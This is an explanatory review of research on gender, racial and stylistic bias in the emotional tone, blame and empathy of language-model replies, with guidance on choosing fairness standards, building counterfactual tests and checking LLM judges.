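In intimate conflicts, men received full blame about 23 percentage points more often than women on average, and 9 points less empathy. Replies to men also contained about three more punitive words, and a larger share of their text was instructions or accusations. In public conflicts, the gap in full blame was about 6 points. The gap in intimate conflicts narrowed as the misconduct became more serious, but did not disappear. Kimi 2.5 had the smallest gap in intimate conflicts, partly because its replies blamed nearly everyone.

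The intimate prompts described conflicts in which men always had girlfriends and women always had boyfriends, so switching the user's gender also switched the partner's. The same gap would appear whether the models were harsher on men who behave badly or more protective of women who are treated badly.

In the public conflicts, only the user's gender changed and the other person's stayed unspecified, so the 6-point gap there is evidence that the user's gender matters. But subtracting 6 from 23 would not give the effect of the partner's gender, because couples' quarrels and disputes at work also differ in other ways.

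### Separating the two causes

In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) used 11,270 disputes from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others vote on whether the poster was at fault. GPT-4o rewrote each dispute in four versions, one for each combination of a male or female poster and a male or female opponent. Four models then judged whether the poster was at fault.

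Making the person being judged a woman lowered the odds of blame by 9% to 52%, depending on the model. Making the other person a woman had a much larger effect, multiplying the odds of blame by 2.7 to 9.2.

For example, one narrator refused to move near a partner's university because the degree seemed unlikely to justify the rent and debt. All four models judged the narrator not at fault when he was a man with a boyfriend. When the partner was a girlfriend instead, three of them judged him at fault, and one wrote that he had ignored her "educational goals and aspirations".

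Verdicts changed less overall than these multiples suggest. Odds are the probability of blame divided by the probability of no blame, and the multiples describe how those odds shift for a given dispute. Most disputes were clear enough that changing a gender made no difference to the verdict. The verdict changed in 5% to 19% of comparisons, and 64% to 73% of those changes favoured women. After subtracting the changes that favoured men, the net shift towards women was about 2% to 5% of all comparisons.

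Changing one partner's gender also turns a different-sex couple into a same-sex one, which might affect the verdict. Sharma and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 6,855 disputes that did not involve romantic partners. In all four models, the odds of blaming the person being judged were still about two to four times as high when the other person was a woman. Three of the four models still showed statistically significant leniency towards women being judged.

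Part of the 23-point gap in GAMA-Bench therefore probably comes from the partner's gender. The size of that part is unknown because Si and colleagues analysed advice about clear misconduct, while Sharma and colleagues asked for verdicts on disputes where the narrator was often blameless.

In some disputes, Llama 3.1 blamed the narrator only when the other person was a woman. Reddit users had also found the narrator at fault in 44% of these disputes, compared with 17% of those where the verdict did not change. In many of the changed cases, the model agreed with the human vote when a woman was affected and was too lenient when a man was. The verdict to correct in those cases is the lenient one, which means taking harm to men more seriously.

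Models may not have copied this pattern from human judgements. *Moral judgments in online discourse are not biased by gender* (Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales) found that people's self-disclosed gender did not bias how others judged them online. The size of the gap in models also depends on the test. In a November 2026 paper described in *AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?* (Popular AI, 2026), men received only 0.16 points more fault on a scale from 0 to 7.

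### Model size, post-training and reasoning

Si and colleagues also ran GAMA-Bench on small versions of Qwen3. The table shows how many percentage points more often each version assigned full blame to men. Sizes are in billions of weights.

| Version of Qwen3 | Intimate conflicts | Public conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 3.3 | 11.4 |
| 1.7B | 8.5 | 5.9 |
| 4B | 23.6 | 1.5 |
| 8B | 25.6 | −0.6 |
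| 4B, pretrained only | 7.5 | 9.9 |
| 4B, later version trained to follow instructions | 25.6 | 12.9 |
| 4B, later version trained to reason first | 38.4 | 6.7 |

The researchers conclude that larger models are more biased. In intimate conflicts, the gap in full blame did grow with model size, but the smallest model rarely assigned full blame to anyone, which left little room for a gap. In public conflicts, this gap shrank and then vanished as models got larger, while the gaps in punitive wording and instructions grew. Larger models may therefore express the bias differently.

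The model trained to follow instructions had a larger gap in full blame than the one with only pretraining, especially in intimate conflicts. By contrast, Eloundou and colleagues found that gender stereotypes in ChatGPT became much rarer after reinforcement learning. The two findings are compatible, since raters can teach a model to avoid stereotypes and still reward sterner advice to men. However, a model with only pretraining is poor at giving advice, so its replies are hard to compare with those of a finished chatbot.

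Reasoning before answering did not remove the bias. The reasoning version had a larger gap than the instruction-following version in intimate conflicts and a smaller one in public conflicts. These were small models from a single family, so the results are weak evidence of how reasoning affects the largest models.

### Names, dialect and writing style

Users rarely state their gender, but their names may suggest it. In the name-swapping tests described earlier, Eloundou and colleagues found no significant difference in the accuracy or clarity of replies to users with names typical of different genders or races. Harmful gender stereotypes were most common in comparisons of White-sounding names and least common in comparisons of Asian-sounding names. The researchers noted that swapping names cannot detect bias related to how people write or what they write about.

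*It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) examined writing style directly. Linguistic research has found that women more often use hedges such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", words such as "we" and "our", and expressive adjectives such as "lovely". The researchers took 427 requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters from a collection of real chatbot conversations. GPT-4 rewrote each request in two styles, one with these features and one that was direct and neutral. In the first style, "Compose an email to schedule a mid-year review with your team" became "Let's compose an email together".

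Four models then carried out the requests. Requests in the style associated with women produced text with shorter words and a lower reading level, most consistently in emails and job applications. GPT-4's responses to these requests were also less formal. Its responses to both styles were equally polite, although the requests differed greatly in politeness.

The researchers also added "Sign off as" and a common man's or woman's name to the prompt. The name had virtually no effect on the text, while the effect of style remained. In this test, an audit that swapped only names would have missed that effect, and removing names from the prompt would not have reduced it.

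The models may have been imitating the tone of the requests rather than reacting to gender, although differences in the requests' complexity explained at most about a third of the variation in the replies. "Let's compose an email together" could also sound like an invitation to collaborate, and one model answered it by addressing the user and offering a basic structure to start from. Human readers found the rewritten requests slightly less realistic than genuine ones. Whatever the cause, people who write this way get different text, and women are more likely to do so.

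Plainer text could weaken a job application, but it may suit a condolence letter or an apology better than formal text. Van Koevering and Field tested only workplace documents, so it is unknown whether a hesitant style also changes the warmth of a supportive reply.

Dialect has similar effects. Van Koevering and Field cite studies by Hofmann and colleagues, Deas and colleagues, and Fleisig and colleagues, in which models responded to African American or Nigerian English with stereotypes or incorrect content. A misreading of anger like the one in African American tweets might also explain part of the lower empathy that Black posters received in the audit of real posts, but nobody has tested this.

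### Messages written for a chosen audience

Sometimes the reader is not the user, as when a charity asks a model to write an appeal to older women. Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, had GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large write short messages about energy and climate for men or women in four age groups. In the main test, the prompts also specified a US region and a theme, such as patriotism or health, and each model wrote 440 messages.

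To measure how forcefully each message tried to persuade, Islam added three scores:

persuasion = agency + certainty + 0.1 × number of commands

Agency compares verbs that suggest control with verbs that do not. Certainty compares words such as "will" and "must" with hedges such as "might" and "could":

certainty = (certain words − hedges) / (certain words + hedges)

A score of 1 means that a message contains only certain words, and −1 means that it contains only hedges.

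| Model | Certainty, messages to women | Certainty, messages to men |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.19 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.3 | −0.32 | −0.18 |
| Mistral Large | −0.26 | −0.14 |

All three models hedged significantly more when they wrote to women. The combined persuasion score was also higher for men with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, but the difference was not significant with Mistral. Certainty is a more reliable measure than the combined score, because the published averages for the score's three parts do not add up to the published total. Mistral's messages to women contained slightly more commands, so the models were not gentler with women in every respect.

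The pattern for formality differed from that in workplace writing. Llama 3.3 was significantly more formal in messages to women, and the other two models showed no significant difference. A model may thus write more formally to a woman but less formally for a user whose style is typical of women, so the two cases need separate tests.

Messages for people over 65 contained far more warm words, such as "kind" and "caring". In messages from GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the odds that a stereotype-related word was one of these warm words were about six times as high for people over 65 as for the other age groups. The size of the effect is very uncertain because this result comes from a smaller test with only four messages per age group from each model.

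The task was to tailor messages to an audience, so some difference between them was expected. But the assumptions that women were less sure about energy policy and that older people needed more affection came from the models, not the prompts.

*Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports the same gender pattern in persuasive messages that 13 models wrote to men and women. All 13 used more emotional and communal language for women, and more direct and assertive language for men.

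## Choosing the standard an unbiased text must meet

Calling any of these differences a bias assumes a standard for unbiased text, which researchers often leave unstated. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers on AI bias from four leading venues and found that 155 gave no working definition of bias. This matters for emotional text because reasonable definitions conflict.

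### Four possible standards

Each standard below compares what a model writes for people of different groups in the same situation. P(emotion | situation, group) is the probability that the model expresses or attributes an emotion, given the situation and the person's group.

- Equal emotion: the emotional content is the same whatever the group, so P(emotion | situation, group A) = P(emotion | situation, group B) for every emotion. Other words may differ.
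- Reported emotion: P(emotion | situation, group) = the share of that group's members who report the emotion in that situation.
- Equal help: replies meet people's needs equally well in every group, measured on one scale of quality. The wording and even the tone may differ.
- Group-blindness: the reply never mentions the group and does not depend on it, so P(reply | situation, group) = P(reply | situation) for every possible reply.

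A group-blind model also meets the equal-emotion standard, because identical replies contain identical emotions. It may still fail the equal-help standard. For example, advice to go for a drink with friends is less useful to an observant Muslim than to most other people. The equal-help standard also needs a minimum level of quality, or a developer could meet it by making every reply equally bad.

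The standard of reported emotion is close to that of Kamruzzaman and colleagues, who want a model's answers to match those of real people from a culture. They add that a model should not assume everyone in a culture feels alike. This makes the standard hard to meet, because the model has to reproduce the spread of people's answers. Even a model with perfect probabilities would fail under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token and so gives the same answer to a prompt each time.

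### Three test cases

Suppose two friends argue about an unpaid loan, and a user asks a model what one of them is feeling. Gender has no bearing on the quarrel. Equal emotion works well here because it requires the model to choose anger as often for a man as for a woman. Group-blindness also works well, and a developer can largely achieve it by replacing names and pronouns with neutral ones. Equal help is too weak, since a model could tell men to demand the money and women to save the friendship, and raters might find both answers equally useful. Reported emotion would make the answer depend on a survey. If women reported sadness slightly more often, the model would have to describe women as sad slightly more often too.

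In a second case, a user writes that her father has died and that the funeral is at the mosque tomorrow. A group-blind reply would have to ignore the mosque. Equal emotion allows the reply to mention it, provided the reply is as warm as one to a Catholic whose father's funeral is at a church. Equal help fits better because it also covers whether the practical advice suits a burial the next day. It would expose refusals too, such as those Llama 2 often gave when asked about Muslim personas. Reported emotion is risky here because even accurate data on how Muslims grieve could not show whether this daughter is numb, angry with her brother or relieved after a long illness.

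The user's own message justifies the different wording. If she had mentioned neither the mosque nor her faith, and the model had inferred her religion from her name, its Islamic phrases would be based on a guess.

Suppose a Black user writes that a colleague called him a racial slur and that their manager laughed. A group-blind reply would have to treat this as ordinary rudeness. It might suggest a friendly chat with the colleague without mentioning that racial harassment at work is illegal in many countries.

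Equal emotion is hard to apply here because it needs a counterfactual pair. Changing "Black" to "White" changes the event as well as the person, since much of a slur's force comes from the group it targets. Surveys could help a model recognize the range of reactions to racist abuse, but not identify which one this user is having. Under equal help, a developer could compare the reply with replies to people who report other serious abuse at work, such as sexual harassment. The opposite mistake, which Goel and colleagues call compassionate othering, is less of a danger here because the user himself connected his distress with his race.

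A sensible default is therefore to require equal emotion when a model guesses or invents someone's feelings, and equal help when it replies to a person. Group-blindness suits only tasks where the group could not reasonably matter.

### Equal treatment and real differences

The best argument for an equal baseline is that there is no agreed distribution of emotions by gender. The ISEAR survey can't supply one because its design fixed the mix of emotions. The psychological work that Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues cite is mainly about stereotypes, such as the belief that men are dominant and women nurturing, and stereotypes are poor evidence of what men and women feel. Without better data, a developer can at least explain the choice of a 50:50 split between men and women.

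One objection is that groups may express the same feelings differently. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues cite work by Levant and Pryor on the expectation that men suppress sadness. This expectation can limit the emotions men show, so men might feel sad as often as women but write about it less. Kamruzzaman and colleagues cite a study of film dialogue in which Indian films often presented shame as collective and visible to others, while Western films tended to present it as private. Film scripts are better evidence of storytelling conventions than of people's feelings, but those conventions still matter when a model writes fiction. Stories that treat shame the same way in every setting may be unconvincing.

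Even where a real difference exists, an average says little about an individual. Suppose, purely for illustration, that after a certain quarrel 55% of women feel sadness and 45% anger, and that the figures for men are reversed. A model that always chose sadness for women and anger for men would be right 55% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. A model that met the reported-emotion standard, by choosing sadness at random for 55% of women, would be right even less often:

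0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 50.5%

A remark such as "I wanted to throw my phone at the wall" would be far more informative than the gender of the person who made it. There is more reason to follow group averages in fiction, where there is no real person to misread, but the writer's wishes matter more than either the average or an equal split.

### When a model should treat groups differently

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that fairness research has gone too far towards group-blindness. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring which group people belong to. One of these, BOLD, measures bias by whether generated text associates some groups with negative emotions more often than others. By that measure, a model that wrote angry stories about victims of racist abuse might look biased.

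Difference awareness is their term for a model's ability to treat groups differently where it should. They measure it with eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. In half of each set, the right answer is to distinguish between two groups, and in the other half it is to treat them alike. Four sets concern facts, including US law on religious dress at work. The other four concern values, such as who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume contest, a Lakota tribal member or a Caucasian American.

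They used two scores:

difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions made where groups should be treated alike)

Suppose a model correctly distinguishes between groups in 600 of 1,000 questions where it should, and also distinguishes between them in 200 of 1,000 questions where it should not. It scores 600/1,000 = 0.60 on difference awareness and 600/(600 + 200) = 0.75 on contextual awareness. A model that always distinguished between groups could score 1 on difference awareness, but no more than 0.5 on contextual awareness.

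Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two older fairness tests, but rarely above 0.75 on these. Across ten models, the more capable ones had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. When Wang and colleagues told three of the larger models to be unbiased, difference awareness fell in nearly every case. For instance, a model might correctly answer that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then deny it when told to be unbiased. A support chatbot given such an instruction might likewise play down racism that a user reported. That is a guess, because the tests used multiple-choice questions and largely Western norms, and included no supportive replies.

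Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, think models can recognize relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is a simpler rule. They had ten models, some of them from 2026, first decide whether a question called for different treatment and then answer it. When each model was tested on the four question sets about values, this method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of the 40 combinations.

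But the first step was unreliable. The table shows how often five of the models decided that a question called for different treatment. The correct figure is 50% in every column.

| Model | More harmful assumption | More harmful phrase | Representation in jobs | Cultural appropriation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54% | 64% | 100% | 65% |
| GLM-5.1 | 87% | 100% | 68% | 4% |
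| Kimi K2.6 | 26% | 99% | 38% | under 1% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 28% | 33% | 97% | 11% |

The wording of the prompts may explain some of this, because they called the two options "Liberty" and "Difference", after the philosopher John Rawls, and a model could easily class the freedom to wear a costume as a matter of liberty. But giving the models the correct first decision did not reliably help. On the sets about harmful assumptions and phrases, their final answers were about as good when they were given deliberately wrong decisions as when they were given correct ones. It would be unwise to let a model decide for itself when a user's group matters.

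For open-ended tasks such as stories, Wang and colleagues suggest letting the user choose. Their example is a translation tool that offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for a gender-neutral Turkish sentence. A writing tool could similarly offer two versions of a quarrel, one where the character is angry and one where the character is sad.

### The US dispute over demographic correction

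President Donald Trump's executive order of July 23, 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), treats some corrections for demographic bias as biases themselves. The distortions it attributes to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) include "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" and the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that are truthful on factual questions and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into these models unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

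The order and the research on difference awareness both cite similar mistakes by AI models. The order describes a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images, and Wang and colleagues cite Google Gemini's images of racially diverse Nazis. The order blames developers who put DEI ahead of accuracy, while Wang and colleagues blame a failure to recognize when groups really differ. The two conflict directly over affirmative action, because in Wang and colleagues' test the correct answer is sometimes to favour an underrepresented group.

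The order does not mention emotional text, and its rule on truthfulness would rarely apply to a story or a condolence letter. A policy of making male and female characters angry equally often is more open to challenge, because a critic could call it manipulation of representation. Publishing the policy would help, since vendors can meet the neutrality rule by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. Acknowledging racism that a user has reported seems safer, because the user raised the subject.

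The order was still in force in late 2026, but agencies were applying it differently. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Office of Management and Budget, 2025), which required agencies to write the two principles into new contracts. Vendors must provide basic documents about their models, and agencies may ask for the results of bias tests. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless the office extends it. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, objected that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves.

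The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, first tightened its rules and then loosened them. A draft contract clause from March 2026 required only "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance with the principles, while the June draft required contractors to ensure it, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The final clause took effect on October 19. It mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and requires "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factually, as Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The government may still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". The agency has not yet begun formal rulemaking.

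The Pentagon was stricter. In an October 20 memo, it told purchasing officials that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory and gave them template contract language (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

The General Services Administration's clause requires a contractor to report within seven days any change that materially increases bias in a model's output, which is hard to do without first deciding what counts as bias.

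### Writing the standard down

A developer who chooses a standard after seeing the results can simply choose one that the model passes. It is better to write the standard down before any testing, and a page or two is enough:

1. List the kinds of text the product writes. For each, note whose treatment is at stake: the user, a person in the text or the intended audience.
2. Decide for each kind whether a person's group may affect the text, and give the reason. Ask members of the groups concerned to check the decision.
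3. Choose a standard for each kind and word it so that a model could fail. For stories about quarrels, it might be that the shares of angry men and angry women differ by no more than three percentage points. For bereavement replies, it might be an average of at least 4 out of 5 for usefulness in every religious group, with no two groups more than 0.2 apart.
4. Add examples of differences that are acceptable and differences that are not. A reply to a Muslim user may mention tomorrow's burial, for example, but it may not be less warm.
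5. Date the document and record who approved it. If the standard changes after testing begins, keep the old version, explain the change and report the results under both.

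## Building a test and measuring the gap between groups

Once the standard is on paper, a developer can build a test that the model could fail. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Write neutral scenarios, such as an unpaid loan between friends, that give no clue to anyone's group. Ask members of each group whether the situation would mean the same to them.
2. Make one copy per group and change only the words that mark the group. Add a control copy with an irrelevant detail such as "I'm a teacher", as Goel and colleagues did.
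3. Generate several outputs for each copy, using the decoding settings of the finished product.
4. Score every output without telling the scorer which group it belongs to.
5. Subtract the scores within each scenario, so that the test never compares a funeral with a birthday.
6. Report the size of the gap and its uncertainty, along with the prompts, model version and decoding settings.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues built an early test in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (2019). They wrote ten sentence openings for each attribute, such as "My friend is a/an [occupation], and we...", and generated 1,000 continuations of every filled-in version. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, wrote more positive continuations about bakers than about accountants.

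### Choosing the marker and the wording

The marker can be an explicit label ("I am a woman"), a name or a way of writing. A label gives the clearest test of cause, but researchers must take care to change only one thing. In *Bias Beyond English* (2023), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues replaced "boy" with "girl" in sentences such as "The conversation with that boy was irritating". Using "woman" would also have changed the person's age, "lady" would have changed the level of formality, and "sister" would have changed the relationship.

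One test for anti-Turkish bias in German compared "the Turk" with a plain "him", because people rarely mention the nationality of someone from the majority. This wording sounds natural, but a difference between the two versions could come from mentioning any nationality at all rather than from anti-Turkish bias. Adding a version with "the Dane" would help separate these explanations.

Names are less conspicuous than labels, but a name can also suggest age, class or religion. It is safer to use many names, as Huang and colleagues did with 17 for each gender, and to check that no single name produces the result. Dialect changes many words at once, so its speakers should confirm that both versions mean the same thing. Dialect is still worth testing because, in the workplace requests that Van Koevering and Field studied, writing style changed the generated text and names hardly did.

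The wording of the scenario also affects the measured gap. Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, gave GPT-2 two published sets of prompts about men and women and measured toxicity, meaning rude or hostile language. In ten-token continuations, text about women was 27% more toxic than text about men with one set and 7% more toxic with the other. When they lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6, text about men became more toxic than text about women.

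Small changes in wording can alter the results of a bias test. Gallegos and colleagues cite work by Selvam and others in which swapping in a synonym or adding an adjective drastically changed the scores on two bias benchmarks. A developer should therefore write each scenario in several ways and report how much the gap between groups varies across the versions.

### The distance between two sets of scores

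Suppose a classifier gives every reply a sentiment score from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). One could count the replies above 0.5 in each group, but a threshold of 0.6 might give a different answer. Huang and colleagues avoid choosing by averaging over all thresholds. The result is the Wasserstein-1 distance:

W₁(A, B) = average, over all thresholds t from 0 to 1, of |share of A's scores above t − share of B's scores above t|

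When both groups have the same number of scores, there is an easier way to get the same result. Sort each list, pair the lowest with the lowest and so on, and average the absolute differences. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Lowest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to men | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Replies to women | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
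| Difference | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | |

W₁ = (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.0 + 0.2 + 0.3) / 5 = 0.20

The two means are equal, so comparing averages would not show that women get replies ranging from bleak to cheerful while men get steady ones. For comparison, the distance between GPT-2's texts about bakers and its texts about accountants was 0.13.

Huang and colleagues build two measures on this distance. For M scenarios and K groups, there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs of groups, and:

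individual fairness = [2 / (M × K(K − 1))] × sum of W₁ over every scenario and every pair of groups

group fairness = (1/K) × sum, over the groups, of W₁(that group's scores, everyone's scores)

On both measures, a lower score means a fairer model. The individual measure compares versions of the same scenario, whereas the group measure first pools all the scenarios, which can hide a bias. If a model writes gloomier stories about women than men at work, and gloomier stories about men than women at home, the pooled scores for women and men may look alike, but the individual measure would still detect both differences.

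### The gap among several groups

A correction can make a model sound kinder to everyone and leave its bias untouched. Feng, Fang and Evans (2026), in *The Illusion of Debiasing*, therefore separate the overall tone from the average gap between groups:

gap = [2 / (K(K − 1))] × sum of |mean of group i − mean of group j| over all pairs of groups

change in gap = gap after the correction − gap before it

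A positive change means that the correction has widened the gap. In the following invented example, all three groups' average sentiment rises by 0.2:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.2 |
| After | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.2 |

The change in gap is zero, but anyone who looked only at Group A would see its score triple and might think the bias had shrunk.

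An average over pairs can also hide one badly treated group. If eleven groups have equal scores and a twelfth scores 0.3 lower, only 11 of the 66 pairs differ, and the average gap is 0.05. It helps to report the largest difference too.

Neither this gap nor the Wasserstein distance shows which group gets worse scores. To find out, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues subtracted the minority version's score from the majority version's in each pair and averaged the differences. Because positive and negative differences can cancel out, they also tabulated how individual scores changed. One German classifier often switched from "very positive" to "very negative" when the person belonged to a minority, while another made many smaller changes.

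### What sentiment scores miss

Because anger and sadness are both negative, "I'm furious that he lied" and "I'm heartbroken that he lied" could receive the same sentiment score. If a model always described men as furious and women as heartbroken, the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' scores could therefore be zero. Measuring this difference requires a scorer that distinguishes emotions.

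An emotion lexicon is a list of words with ratings for qualities such as sadness, fear or dominance. Dominance ratings are useful here because anger suggests more control than sadness does. *BOLD* (2021), a set of 23,679 prompts taken from the openings of Wikipedia articles, introduced a way to combine the ratings. As Gallegos and colleagues give the formula, with r as the rating of each word:

score = sum of (sign of r × r²) / sum of |r|

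Squaring gives strong words more weight. If a text contains one word rated 0.8 and one rated −0.2, its score is (0.64 − 0.04) / 1.0 = 0.60, whereas the plain average is 0.30.

Word lists score each word separately, so "she was not angry" counts as anger. They also don't identify whose feeling a word describes. Classifiers can make a similar mistake. In an example from Akyürek and colleagues, a classifier gave a sentence about an assault on a bride a toxicity score of 0.98 out of 1, although the sentence did not demean her. For stories, the scorer has to connect each emotion with a character.

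Scoring supportive replies requires an empathy scale, such as the three-part one that Gabriel and colleagues used. Other scales measure whether a reply dismisses emotions or gives unsolicited advice. An LLM judge can apply any of these scales, and can also check for problems that no existing scale covers, such as blaming a user's distress on their identity.

### Scorers with biases of their own

A scorer can report a gap between groups that does not exist in the model's text. Gallegos and colleagues cite evidence that sentiment classifiers wrongly rate statements about disabled people, poor people and people with mental illness as negative. Dialect causes similar errors, such as the false detection of anger in African American tweets described earlier. Dorn and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini missed joy four times as often in that dialect. If a model wrote equally happy dialogue for Black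 and white characters but used the dialect only for the Black characters, a scorer with these errors would report less joy and more anger for them.

Developers can check for this by swapping the group words in a finished text and scoring it again. The rest of the text stays the same, so any change in the score comes from the scorer. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues ran this test on classifiers for product reviews in Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and German, with English for comparison. They found gender bias in all four languages, often against men, and the English classifiers tended to be the least biased. A scorer that passes this test in English may therefore fail it in another language.

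Testing for dialect bias requires human labels, since swapping words cannot test for it. People who speak the dialect should label a sample of the texts, and the developer should then compare the scorer's false positives and misses between groups. Labels from outsiders could hide the problem. On joy, anger and disgust, the models in the tweet study agreed more with annotators who did not speak the dialect than with those who did.

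Using scorers that work in different ways also helps. Huang and colleagues used a commercial sentiment service, a trained classifier and a simple count of positive and negative words. The word count had the lowest correlation with human ratings (0.67, compared with 0.75 for the service and 0.79 for the classifier), but it had no learned associations with names or countries.

Reporting only one scorer's result is wrong when scorers disagree about a gap. On the same GPT-2 text, Akyürek and colleagues found slightly more positive sentiment for women with a word-based tool and slightly less with a trained classifier. Feng and colleagues compared a word-based tool with an LLM judge on newer models. The two agreed on the direction of 76% of the changes in average tone, but only 54% of the changes in the gap between groups, which is little better than random guessing. Each group's average came from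 about four texts, so chance probably explains much of the disagreement. Even so, a scorer that measures tone adequately can still be too noisy to measure bias.

### Checking an LLM judge

The best evidence on judging empathy comes from *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025). Crowdworkers, language models and three communication experts rated 200 real conversations using questions from four empathy scales. The table shows their agreement as a weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The language model judge in the table is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

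| What the question asks about | Between pairs of experts | Between experts and judge |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.62 to 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Exploring feelings | 0.74 to 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Warmth or concern | 0.35 to 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Understanding of feelings | 0.26 to 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.35 to 0.51 | 0.17 |

Across all 21 questions, median agreement with the experts was 0.60 for the judge and 0.33 for crowdworkers. The judge sometimes appears to beat the experts because the comparison used the median of their three ratings, which is less erratic than one person's. Its poor result on dismissing emotions is a concern for bias tests, since dismissal is one way a reply can fail someone.

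Two smaller checks are also encouraging. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), agreement between LLM judges and clinically trained experts on supportive replies ranged from 0.63 to 0.72. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) compared a model with trained students. Agreement was lowest on emotional warmth and highest on understanding, although the experts in the table had found understanding harder. Agreement on one kind of conversation therefore doesn't reliably predict agreement on another, so a developer should repeat the check on the product's own text.

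Experts are also an imperfect standard. Kumar and colleagues found that support seekers' own ratings were closer to the crowdworkers' than to the experts' on most of the questions the seekers answered. The researchers suspect that both the seekers and the crowdworkers were generous. Still, although a high expert score shows that a reply follows good practice, only the seeker can judge whether it was comforting.

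Some judges give nearly everything top marks. In *EmplifAI* (2026), a study of Japanese medical dialogues, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave one model an average of 5 out of 5 for empathy, while human raters gave it 4.03. A judge like that can't detect a gap, because every group gets a 5. One solution is to have the judge compare replies directly. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), which tested replies to speakers with different accents, the judge rated each reply separately and also picked the best and worst from sets of matched replies. The order of the replies should be varied, since judges tend to prefer whichever comes first.

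The judge in that study never learned the speaker's accent or gender, which is worth copying because labels describing people can change a judge's choices. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) had six judges choose between two texts with invented labels describing their writers, then swapped the labels. With stories, swapping "educated" and "uneducated" changed how often Alibaba's Qwen3 chose the first story by 74 percentage points, yet its explanations mentioned education only 13% of the time. A judge's stated reasons are therefore weak evidence that it ignored a label. Gender and ethnicity labels had little effect, but they described the writer of the text, so the judges might still react to the gender of the person receiving a reply.

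Real members of a group are still needed as raters, because telling a judge to rate as a member of that group does not reliably make it more representative. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compared judges with the full spread of each group's ratings and found that, averaged across groups, such instructions had little apparent effect on models trained to follow instructions. The average concealed biases in how well the judges matched particular groups.

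### When a judge's errors differ between groups

High overall agreement does not make a judge safe for comparing groups. Suppose it labels each reply "warm" or "not warm". Its sensitivity is the share of warm replies that it labels warm, and its specificity is the share of other replies that it labels not warm. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, starts from this relationship:

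reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

If sensitivity and specificity are the same for both groups, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives:

reported gap = true gap × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 would shrink a true gap of 10 points to 7. The direction would still be right. But if the judge is worse at recognizing warmth in replies to one group, it can reverse the direction, as in this invented example:

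| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that are truly warm | 80% | 84% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Replies the judge labels warm | 78% | 73% |

Group B gets more warm replies, but the judge reports fewer. The remedy is to have people label a sample of replies, estimate both rates from it, and solve the equation for the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

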